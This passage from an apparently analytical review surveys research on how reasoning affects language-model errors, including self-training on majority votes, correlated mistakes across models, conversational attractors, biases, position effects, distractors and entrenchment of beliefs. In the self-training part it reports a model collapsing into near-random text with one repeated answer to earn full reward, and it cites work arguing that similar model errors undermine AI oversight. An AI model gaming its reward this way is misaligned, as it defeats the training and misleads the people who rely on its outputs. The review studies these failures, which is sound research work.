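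Despite these results, majority training usually makes models much better at first. *CoRE* (2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points over the untrained model across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at the whole batch of questions. All the questions change the same weights, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In a large batch, the errors from unrelated wrong labels mostly cancel, because the errors in N such labels add up roughly in proportion to √N, while the part of the update that the questions share grows in proportion to N.

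Across five models, the expected update from majority labels pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement error. In one model's first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. Errors in the labels don't cancel out if they have something in common. The update kept its direction when the researchers corrupted up to 30% of the true labels at random, but not when they corrupted the same share by a common rule that favoured short wrong responses over long right ones.

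The benefit also wears off. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that majority training on a large set of competition problems at first worked about as well as training on true answers, but performance declined after about 400 to 600 steps. The model eventually wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earned the full reward because its answers agreed with each other. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one tested model, a small one specialised in mathematics, remained stable under prolonged majority training.

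These experiments show that rewarding agreement can entrench an error, especially when a model trains on the same questions many times. They are weaker evidence about models trained with true answers, because that reward favors a correct response over a mistake whenever the model produces both for the same question.

### Do other models make the same mistake?

If a wrong answer came only from accidents of one model's training, other models would give the same answer about as often as chance predicts. On a question with m options, two models that each pick a wrong answer independently and at random agree with probability 1/(m − 1), which is 33% for four options and 11% for ten.

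*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different developers and architectures.

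Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the paper subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracies:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models independently answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, they will both be right on 64% and will choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%. Expected agreement is therefore 65.3%, and an observed agreement of 75% would give a κ of 0.28. The paper's version uses the probabilities that the models assign to the options, not just their final choices. By this measure, models' mistakes have become more similar as models have become more capable.

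Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Comparing agreement between models with agreement between samples from the same model better shows how much of a preference is particular to one model. If models always shared the same preferred wrong answer, two models would match as often as two samples from one model. If instead each model always gave the same wrong answer to each question it missed, but those answers sometimes differed between models, samples from one model would always match, and a 60% match between models would mean that their preferred answers differed on 40% of the questions both got wrong.

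In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on GPQA Diamond matched each other 65% to 77% of the time, not far above the 60% between models. This suggests that many models share much of the same preference for particular mistakes. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ. Faulty answer keys may also explain some of the agreement between accurate models.

It seems to be much rarer for all models to give the same unofficial answer, since this happened on only two questions in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*. Many errors may therefore be shared by some models but not all.

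Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning on and off, so their results don't show whether reasoning leads models to the same mistake or to different ones. Althoubi's records could help, since all the models answered the same questions, but the paper doesn't report how often different models' errors matched. If reasoning increased agreement among each model's own answers but not between the answers of different models, its effect would be specific to each model.

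### Conversations that settle into model-specific patterns

In mathematics, an attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a process approaches from many different starting points and then stays close to. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, which is the attractor. The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin. If a model had an attractor for a question, its reasoning traces would reach the same answer even if they began with different steps.

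Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for something similar in debates. In "self-play", two copies of one model discussed a controversial topic for 20 turns, one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They ran these debates on 20 topics with each of seven models, and ran ten-turn debates with Claude Opus 4.5. They converted every response into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the result reflected how the models talked more than what they talked about.

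The debates began close together and moved apart, with each model's conversations heading for their own region. To measure how distinct these regions were, Ko and Geiping calculated a basin separation score from the final responses:

S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of model A's final responses from their centre, and d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between A's final responses and those of the nearest other model, B. (They use "basin" for the region where conversations end, not for the set of starting points.)

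| Model | Basin separation score |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 |

Ko and Geiping take scores above 1 as evidence that the regions are separate, but the score can't fall below 1. If D is the distance between the two centres, the definition is equivalent to

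S(A) = 1 + W(B)/W(A) + D²/W(A)

Two models with the same centre and spread would score 2. Half the scores in the table are lower, which is possible only if the nearest model's responses are more tightly clustered than model A's and its centre lies within the typical spread of model A's responses. Even a high score could occur because the nearest model's responses are widely scattered. The score alone therefore doesn't establish that the regions are distinct.

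The control runs are better evidence because the conversations still separated by model when both copies received the neutral role of "discussant", so the assigned positions didn't cause the pattern. Repeating some of the debates with three random seeds led to similar regions each time, and a different method of converting text into numbers gave similar results.

Talking to a different model can often shift a model well away from the endpoint it usually reaches with a copy of itself. On average, the final responses of two different models were 23.6% closer together than when each talked to its own copy. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, and GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does when talking to its own copy.

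Anthropic had described a more extreme case in 2025. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophical discussion to mutual gratitude, and then to symbols and a very small vocabulary. Anthropic called this end state "spiritual bliss". One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplified the other's positive tone, so a small bias grew with every turn.

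### From conversations to a single trace

A model writing a reasoning trace also builds on its own earlier text, so a slight preference for one answer could grow the way the positive tone is thought to have grown. Attractors in reasoning are therefore plausible, but the debates don't show that they exist.

Ko and Geiping measured the style and content of conversations on questions with no correct answer. A model with a recognisable style could still give different answers each time, or share its wrong answers with models that write differently. The closest they came to measuring answers was a questionnaire on which the models rated their own position from 1 to 5 after each turn. In the runs with neutral roles, each model settled at its own level, with Grok 4.1 more supportive of the statements and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. The ratings didn't simply become more extreme, as one might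 expect from the feedback explanation.

A direct test would give several models the same question and start each of them from partial traces that lean towards different wrong answers. If a model had its own preferred wrong answer, its traces would end there from most of these starts, while other models' traces would end elsewhere. Ko and Geiping didn't run such a test on single traces. Ballon and colleagues came closest when they had one model continue another's mistaken trace, but they counted how often it repeated the other model's error, not how often it returned to its own preferred wrong answer.

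## Whether reasoning removes the influence of irrelevant details

Some wrong answers come more from the wording of the question than from the model's own preferences. A number mentioned in passing, the order of the options or an applicant's sex can change an answer even when it is irrelevant. If a reasoning trace functions as careful deliberation, it should weaken these effects.

Most studies of irrelevant details give a model two versions of a question that differ only in one such detail, then compare the answers. Researchers can do this without an answer key because the right answer should be the same for both versions. They do need to allow for random variation between samples, and the detail must really be irrelevant, which is hard to guarantee.

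### Anchors, frames and other cognitive biases

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) applied this design to six biases known from human psychology. They include anchoring, in which an estimate drifts towards a number mentioned beforehand, and framing, in which a choice depends on whether its outcomes appear as gains or losses. The test used 30 scenarios about business decisions, five for each bias, and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models answered ten times for each version and setting, on a scale of 7 or 11 options, for a total of 12,350 calls.

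The bias score for a scenario is

s = k · (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

where μ_C is the average option chosen in the plain version, μ_T the average in the version with the irrelevant detail, and n the number of options. The factor k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. If a model's average choice on an 11-option scale moves from 5 to 6.6 when an anchor appears, and people shift the same way, the score is 0.16.

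Reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts. The average absolute score was 0.031 higher for reasoning models than for matched models answering directly (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074, p = .157). The models answering directly scored between 0.24 and 0.29 in the OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen families, so the interval allows at most a very small benefit from reasoning. However, absolute scores can't be negative, so random variation between samples raises their average. If the reasoning models' answers varied more, that alone could hide a modest improvement.

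The shifts also did not get reliably smaller as a model reasoned for longer, but none of the models reasoned for very long. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 on average. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote roughly 1,300 to 1,600 tokens whatever the limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about reasoning traces of tens of thousands of tokens.

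The models mostly moved in the opposite direction to people:

| Bias | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
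| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

With only five scenarios per bias, just the anchoring and framing results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Claude's and GPT-5.1's overall scores were on the opposite side of zero from the human biases, and moved slightly further from zero as the models used more reasoning tokens.

The detail in the loss-aversion test may not have been irrelevant. Kraishan suggests that the models may have been maximising expected value, which would produce the same reversal on these choices. A model that maximises expected value changes its answer only if the expected values change. If this explanation is right, the two versions were not equivalent, and better reasoning could raise the paper's bias score.

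Longer reasoning fails more clearly on anchoring, which it did not detectably reduce. Kraishan also tested a simple remedy, an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of its size (p = .057). Neither the instruction nor longer reasoning had a statistically significant effect, so the instruction is worth testing on more scenarios but hasn't yet been shown to work better than reasoning.

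### Sex and race in decisions about people

In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect that was mostly harmful. They turned records from three public datasets into short descriptions of people, then made a second version of each that changed only the person's sex or race and any matching pronouns. Three open models with 32 billion parameters predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend within two years, or would default on a credit card. Each model made every prediction with reasoning on and off, using the same weights.

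The counts below cover all nine combinations of model and dataset. A pair "agrees" if the model makes the same prediction for both versions.

| | Agrees with reasoning on | Disagrees with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with reasoning off | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Disagrees with reasoning off | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning resolved 620 of the 688 disagreements that existed without it, but created 3,508 new ones. The share of pairs with conflicting predictions rose from 1.7% to 8.6% overall, and rose in every combination. A smaller test on Gemma and Llama models that were prompted to reason gave similar ratios.

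To see how the disagreements developed, the researchers used prefix truncation, cutting each trace after every tenth of its length. For each pair they calculated

gap_k = P(yes | version A, first k tenths of its trace) − P(yes | version B, first k tenths of its trace)

Where reasoning created a disagreement, the average gap between the model's predictions for the two versions was 0.024 without reasoning and 0.835 after the full trace. The model typically kept its initial prediction for one version and moved to the opposite prediction for the other. Where reasoning resolved a disagreement, the gap shrank from 0.143 to 0.022. Some of this contrast arises because the researchers sorted the pairs by their final predictions. But the 0.835 gap also shows that the model usually became confident in both of its conflicting predictions.

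Each new disagreement means the model changed its initial prediction for one version of the person, so this isn't entrenchment in the sense of sticking to a first answer.

Comparing whole groups instead gave mixed results. The difference between the groups' rates of "yes" predictions grew in four combinations, shrank in four and barely changed in one. New disagreements within pairs can cancel out in this comparison. When Qwen3-32B predicted income, reasoning created 186 disagreements in which only the man got a "yes" and 176 in which only the woman did. Because these nearly balanced, the difference between the groups changed by only about 0.2 percentage points.

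The near-even split also leaves open whether the models were responding to sex at all. Changing one word near the start of a prompt can alter the course of a long reasoning trace, much as sampling a different token can. Pan and colleagues always took the most likely token, which removes random sampling but not sensitivity to small changes in wording. Their main experiment has no control in which the two descriptions differ only by a harmless synonym, so it's unclear how many of the new disagreements any small edit would have produced.

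Their own calculation makes this concern more serious. Suppose reasoning changes a "no" to a "yes" with probability p and a "yes" to a "no" with probability q, independently for the two versions. Then the expected numbers are

created = 2p(1 − p) · (pairs that were both "no") + 2q(1 − q) · (pairs that were both "yes")

resolved = [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] · (pairs that disagreed)

For Qwen3-32B on the income task, p was about 0.08 and q about 0.10, for men and women alike. With these values, the formulas predict about 740 created disagreements and 18 resolved ones, whereas the model created 362 and resolved 75. More disagreements appeared than disappeared mainly because 4,893 pairs started in agreement and only 107 did not. Any process that revises some predictions would tend to have this effect, even if the revisions did not depend on sex.

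In some combinations, though, the new disagreements mostly went against one group. On the reoffending task, reasoning led QwQ-32B to predict in 269 pairs that only the non-White defendant would reoffend, and in 82 that only the White defendant would. The corresponding counts were 116 and 63 for the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and almost equal for Qwen3-32B. Averaging over several reasoning traces could reduce arbitrary disagreements, which are also unfair to the person concerned, but not a consistent bias against one group.

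Pan and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed because they measured different kinds of fairness on different tasks. Among the studies they cite, Kabra and colleagues (2025) found less stereotyping in models trained to reason, and Apsel and Jones (2026) found that reasoning reduced some implicit associations. But Shaikh and colleagues (2023) found that asking models to think step by step led to more stereotyped and harmful answers, and Wu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning increased bias on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In a hiring test by Karvonen and Marks (2025), a reasoning model's interview rates differed by 10–12% across race and gender. These results need not conflict, because a model could reject stereotypes when asked directly and still treat applicants who differ only in race or gender differently.

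### What stereotyped answers look like in the trace

Many BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right choice is "unknown". For example, a question might describe two people of different ages and ask which one is bad with technology. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) had three open reasoning models answer more than 31,000 BBQ questions, then used another model to label the reasoning traces. They counted an answer as biased only if it was wrong and matched the stereotype. Only 0.72% of answers from the two Qwen3 models were biased by this definition.

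The best predictor of a biased answer was "overthinking", in which the model repeatedly second-guessed itself or returned to the same options more than three times. Overthinking predicted bias better than openly stereotyped language did, and the length of the reasoning trace did not fully explain the link. When overthinking occurred with an unsupported assumption or outside claims about a group, up to 30% of answers were biased.

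Overthinking may result from the bias rather than cause it, since traces tend to run long when a model's first guess conflicts with its step-by-step reasoning. Higher effort didn't worsen the bias in GPT-OSS-120B, the third model. Stereotyped answers made up a smaller share of its errors at medium effort than at low effort.

Other results on trace length are mixed. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that longer traces more often ended in wrong answers on BBQ and two similar tests, but the correlations were weak, between −0.15 and −0.23. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' own values influence their estimates, found that longer traces were associated with less bias in most models. For Claude Opus 4.7, this was true on eight of nine questions.

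According to the paper, the correlation between longer reasoning and lower bias does not show that the extra reasoning reduced the bias. Models reasoned for longer, and made more separate estimates, when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold. A model would produce the same correlation if it stopped early when an estimate suited its values and tried again when one didn't, which is itself a source of bias.

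Ramineni and colleagues also tested ways of reducing stereotyped answers. In one, they prompted the models to use only the context and watch for bias. This cut Qwen3-14B's error rate on questions with missing information from 1.30% to 0.16%. But the error rate rose from 11.06% to 29.15% on questions where the context contained the answer, mostly because the model answered "unknown" too often.

Discarding suspicious traces worked better. The researchers sampled eight answers per question, removed those whose traces a judge model had flagged, and took a majority vote among the rest:

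| Model | Biased answers, single sample | Vote over all eight | Vote after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.64% | 2.55% | 1.73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.27% | 4.00% | 2.55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.82% | 16.45% | 11.36% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.36% | 12.36% | 7.36% |

An ordinary vote made little difference to the rate of stereotyped answers for three of the four models, as one would expect if most of those answers were systematic. Filtering lowered the rate for every model and improved accuracy. However, all four models were small, and the Llama models have no reasoning training.

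### The order of options and documents

Reasoning has been more effective against position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of where it appears. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this bias on MMLU by putting the correct answer first in every question, then second, third and fourth. They scored each model by the difference between its best and worst accuracy across the four positions, so a model unaffected by position would score zero. The table compares direct answers with answers given after an instruction to think step by step, all with the models' built-in thinking modes off.

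| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The difference fell for six of the eight models. Turning on the thinking mode reduced it further for DeepSeek-V3.2, while DeepSeek-V4's was already small. Li and colleagues describe thinking models as almost immune to position bias, but they tested the thinking mode only on these two models, both from one developer. Position also mattered much more in some other languages. Even with step-by-step reasoning, the difference was 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic and 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese.

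The researchers also gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the list. Older models often overlooked documents in the middle. The accuracy of both DeepSeek models depended less on the document's position when thinking mode was on. The researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of them and had not picked out the most relevant document in 28%. A reasoning trace is useful here because the model can compare the documents before it chooses one.

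These tests can't show whether reasoning weakens the preference for a position or just makes the model guess less often. A model that works out the correct answer will choose it wherever it appears. If reasoning halved the number of questions a model had to guess on, position bias would fall by about half, even if the model's guesses favoured the same position as before. One could separate these effects by measuring the preference only on questions the model still gets wrong.

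Results on questions without a correct answer suggest that the preference can survive reasoning or even grow. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated the pull of position when four small models chose between economic options, with zero meaning no pull:

| Model | Without reasoning | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
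| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

The pull became much stronger in three models, and in Qwen3-8B it reversed direction and grew stronger. The paper suggests that the models may be rationalising a preference for a position when they reason. Part of the increase may arise because the models' choices generally became less random with reasoning, which can enlarge estimates of the pull. The models were also prompted to reason, so the result may not hold for models trained to do so.

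### Distractors and misleading patterns

Irrelevant material harmed performance most on questions that were easy without it. Gema and colleagues added irrelevant mathematics or computer code to simple counting questions, such as how many fruits the model has if it has an apple and an orange. The answer to every counting question is two. In another task, the model predicts students' grades from their habits. Hours of study correlate strongly with the real grades (0.73), while sleep and stress are much less informative.

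The models failed in different ways as the reasoning budget rose:

| Task | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting with irrelevant mathematics | Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable | Stable |
| Counting with irrelevant Python code | Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Accuracy rose | Stable |
| Predicting grades without examples | Errors grew | No clear trend | Errors grew |

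In its reasoning traces, Claude Opus 4 typically followed the distractor first, then considered the simple, correct answer, and finally went back to the distractor. The last step resembles entrenchment, because the model returned to an early mistake. But the model was almost always right without reasoning, so the reasoning introduced the mistake rather than reinforcing an answer the model already favoured.

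OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring distractors, but it struggled with simple questions that looked like famous puzzles because it applied methods it knew to questions that didn't need them. One question began like the birthday paradox, with a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asked only how many rooms there were. Adding irrelevant sentences made o3 more accurate, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

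On the grade task, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it answered directly. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which it could also plausibly argue affect grades. Including 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades largely fixed the problem, and the model then kept relying mainly on study hours at every reasoning budget. The examples gave it evidence to check its arguments against.

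Gema and colleagues also tested models on 200 logic puzzles that involve matching people to their attributes using a list of clues, some of them distracting. When the models chose how long to reason, their longest traces led to worse answers than their shortest, but results were mixed when the researchers set the reasoning budget. In the longest traces, the models tended to test every possibility and doubt sound deductions, which may again be a sign that they were already struggling.

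Longer reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy when a problem contains irrelevant details. Gema and colleagues found no such loss on an established set of arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. They designed their own tasks to provoke failures, so the results on those tasks don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of longer and shorter traces on four other benchmarks. Without distractors, longer traces did better on two benchmarks and worse on the other two. With highly misleading distractors, they did worse on all four, in every model tested. However, the researchers did not control trace length, so the distractors may have caused both the errors and the longer traces.

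*Revisiting GSM Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, tested 2026 models on an older finding by Apple researchers that adding an irrelevant clause to grade-school math problems makes models fail them. Apple had not released its problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. At first, the new models did almost as badly as the old ones. GPT-5.5 then checked which clauses were strictly irrelevant, and those clauses lowered accuracy only slightly. Many of the supposed distractors could reasonably have changed the answer, so part of the apparent weakness came from the test. Other distractor experiments may have the same problem if nobody has checked the added text.

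### Models as judges

Developers often use one model to grade or compare the answers of others, so its sensitivity to irrelevant details is a practical problem. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models still tended to favour the last option when acting as judges. The paper's explanation is that these models learn from examples in which long reasoning leads to a final answer, so they treat whatever comes last as the more considered conclusion. However, DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a dedicated reasoning model, had a similar preference, so reasoning training may not be the cause.

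The order of the answers affected the reasoning models much less when they judged factual answers than when they predicted which of two responses people would prefer. A model can check a fact and choose the right answer wherever it appears, but it has no similar check for a close question of taste.

The same difference helps explain why reasoning works on some irrelevant details and fails on others. Reasoning reduces the effect of option and document order when the question has an answer that the model can find. It has no measurable effect on anchoring, at least in short traces, perhaps because the scenarios include no better number for the model to use. The model also has nothing to check when it predicts a person's income or future crimes, and reasoning made conflicting decisions more common in those tasks. Distractors are an exception, because reasoning did harm even when the answer was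 easy to find, as in counting two pieces of fruit. The model already had the right answer, so a longer trace gave it more opportunity to use material it should have ignored.

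## How forecasts, opinions and moral verdicts move during reasoning

A model can't check an election forecast while it reasons, and a moral dilemma has no agreed answer to check against. Researchers can still compare the model's view at the start of its reasoning with its view at the end, and some patterns of change are signs of poor reasoning.

### Why a rational change of belief is unpredictable

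Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing but expects to say 70% after another hour of thought. The forecaster already has a reason to believe 70% and should say so now. A rational forecaster can expect to change their mind, but not in a direction they know beforehand. Someone at 60% might be equally likely to end at 90% or at 30%, which average 60%. Statisticians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. If b is the starting belief and Δb the change, then

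E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p between 0 and 1

One question can't reveal a violation, because a belief that rises from 60% to 90% may be responding to a good argument. A pattern over many questions can. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, plot the changes against the starting beliefs, fit a straight line, and take its slope as the score:

M = Σᵢ (Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σᵢ (bᵢ − mean b)²

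For example, take four questions:

| Starting belief | Belief after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.10 |

The average change is 0 and the average starting belief is 0.5, so the top of the fraction is 0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03 = 0.07, the bottom is 0.2, and the score is 0.35. Each belief moved further towards the side it started on, and anyone who knew the starting beliefs could have predicted this. A rational reasoner would score zero on average. A negative score would mean high beliefs tend to fall relative to low ones.

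The slope doesn't detect every predictable change. If a model raised all its beliefs by 0.1, the slope would be zero. A positive slope also doesn't always mean that beliefs became more extreme. If 0.2 fell to 0.05 and 0.8 fell to 0.75, the slope would be about 0.17, although the second belief moved towards 0.5.

### Scores on forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The opinion questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite counterarguments. For the third kind, the model read the abstract and reviews of a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference and decided whether to accept it. Each model reasoned step by step under three conditions: without a system prompt, with an instruction to consider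 that it might be wrong, and with an instruction to argue only for its existing belief.

Of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt, 51 had a positive score, and 48 of those were statistically significant. The three negative scores all came from paper reviews by models told to argue for their existing belief. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. The paper reports 0.086 for reviews, but that figure matches an average that ignores minus signs, and the average with signs included is about 0.057.

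These scores apply to a single reasoning step, roughly a paragraph, so the effect they measure can build up over many steps. If the slope stayed the same for ten steps, a 20-point gap between two forecasts would grow to about 29 points, and the same gap between two opinions would grow to about 53.

The instructions had the expected effect on forecasts. The average score was 0.018 with instructions encouraging self-doubt, 0.031 with no such instructions and 0.062 with instructions to argue one side. Having two copies of a model argue opposite sides worked better, since none of the 18 forecasting scores from these debates differed significantly from zero. On paper reviews, however, all 18 debate scores were positive, so debate doesn't reliably prevent the pattern.

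Researchers can also check forecasts for accuracy once the outcomes are known. He and colleagues used the Brier score, which here is the average squared error of the probability given to the event. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Setups with Martingale Scores near zero did slightly better than 0.25, while those with Martingale Scores around 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper reviews, which they attribute to noisy acceptance decisions.

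The link may depend on how poor these forecasters were. If a model's initial leaning is right only half the time, moving from 60% to 70% confidence in it worsens the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.29. If the leaning is right three-quarters of the time, the same move improves the score from 0.21 to 0.19. A better forecaster could therefore have the same positive slope and benefit from it. Even in this study, beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth on average, so there was some correction as well as entrenchment.

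### Other explanations for a positive slope

A rational model could produce a positive slope by hedging at the start. Many answers begin by surveying both sides and become more definite later, even if the model's underlying estimate never changes. Over ten steps, the average forecasting slope would take a belief from 0.71 to 0.80. A model whose estimate was 0.80 throughout, but whose opening paragraph suggested 0.71, would get the same score as one whose reasoning made it more confident. To match the average opinion score, the opening would have to suggest about 0.61, which is still plausible.

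The accuracy results suggest that harmless hedging doesn't fully explain the scores for forecasts. If the opening statements were merely too cautious, higher scores should have gone with better forecasts, but they went with worse ones. Opinions had higher scores but can't be checked for accuracy, so hedging remains a serious possibility there.

Measurement error works in the other direction. If a starting belief happens to measure too high, the next measurement will probably be lower, which looks like a move back towards the middle. Let V be the variance of the true starting beliefs, s² the variance of the measurement error and β the true slope. If errors at successive steps are independent, the measured slope will be about

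(βV − s²) / (V + s²)

If beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and errors of 0.05, a true slope of zero would be measured as −0.04, and a measured slope of 0.037 would imply a true slope of about 0.08. This noise can't explain the positive scores and may have hidden part of the effect.

The amount of noise depends on the judge. He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole list of reasoning steps and asked it, as an independent observer, how likely it considered the answer after each one, instead of using the models' own probabilities. Strictly, the score therefore measures how predictably a reasoning trace changes its reader's estimate. GPT-4o also rated all the steps in one pass, so its errors probably carried over from one step to the next, which would weaken the downward effect. Its ratings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those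 of two people who each rated about 20 questions.

The study provides little evidence about today's reasoning models because only one of its six models, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning to produce long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was also the least entrenched. Its scores on forecasts and opinions averaged about half those of DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model from the same developer, and its changes of belief were more likely to be towards the truth. One model isn't enough to show that the training made the difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that reasoning training makes entrenchment worse.

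### Moral verdicts with thinking off and on

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, with thinking on and with it off (or at its minimum). The scenarios included trolley problems, in which a person can sacrifice one life to save several, and current disputes such as predictive policing. Each model answered three times per setting, giving a yes-or-no verdict and reporting which ethical framework it used, such as utilitarianism.

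| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The models rarely changed their verdicts, but some of them reasoned very little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used only 33 of the 1,024 tokens it was allowed, about a sentence or two, so its stable verdicts are weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. Qwen3.5 used 80 times as many tokens as Claude and changed its verdict most often, though Gemini used far more tokens than GPT-5.5 and changed its verdict less often.

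Madur suggests that reasoning changes the framework a model chooses to justify its verdict more often than it changes the verdict itself. Part of that difference is probably noise, because the models could choose from six frameworks but only two verdicts. Even with the setting unchanged, the framework varied between the three samples on 4 to 22 scenarios, and the verdict on 0 to 7.

Turning thinking on barely changed overall agreement among the five models. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on. Without thinking, the models were unanimous on 79 scenarios, but they disagreed on four of those with thinking on. On the other 21, which included autonomous weapons and torture to stop a bomb, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. A 4–1 split leaves six agreeing pairs and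 a 3–2 split leaves four. Agreement rose on ten of these disputed scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. This increase isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

The way the scenarios were sorted may also explain some of the movement. The disputed set contains the scenarios on which the models happened to disagree in the first round, so even a second round without thinking would probably bring their answers closer together on some of these and split them on a few of the unanimous ones. Repeating the instant answers and comparing the two rounds would show how much of the movement thinking caused.

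Thinking also made some models treat people more consistently. Ten scenarios each came in three versions with different demographic details. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave conflicting verdicts across versions in three scenarios without thinking and in one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 went from two scenarios to one, while the other two models stayed at one. Pan and colleagues found the opposite for predictions about income and crime, but the improvements here amount to only one or two scenarios per model.

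### Moral verdicts and the way of asking

If reasoning led a model to a settled moral view, its verdict should stay the same when someone asks for it differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They kept each story the same but changed the order of the verdict and explanation, or moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt.

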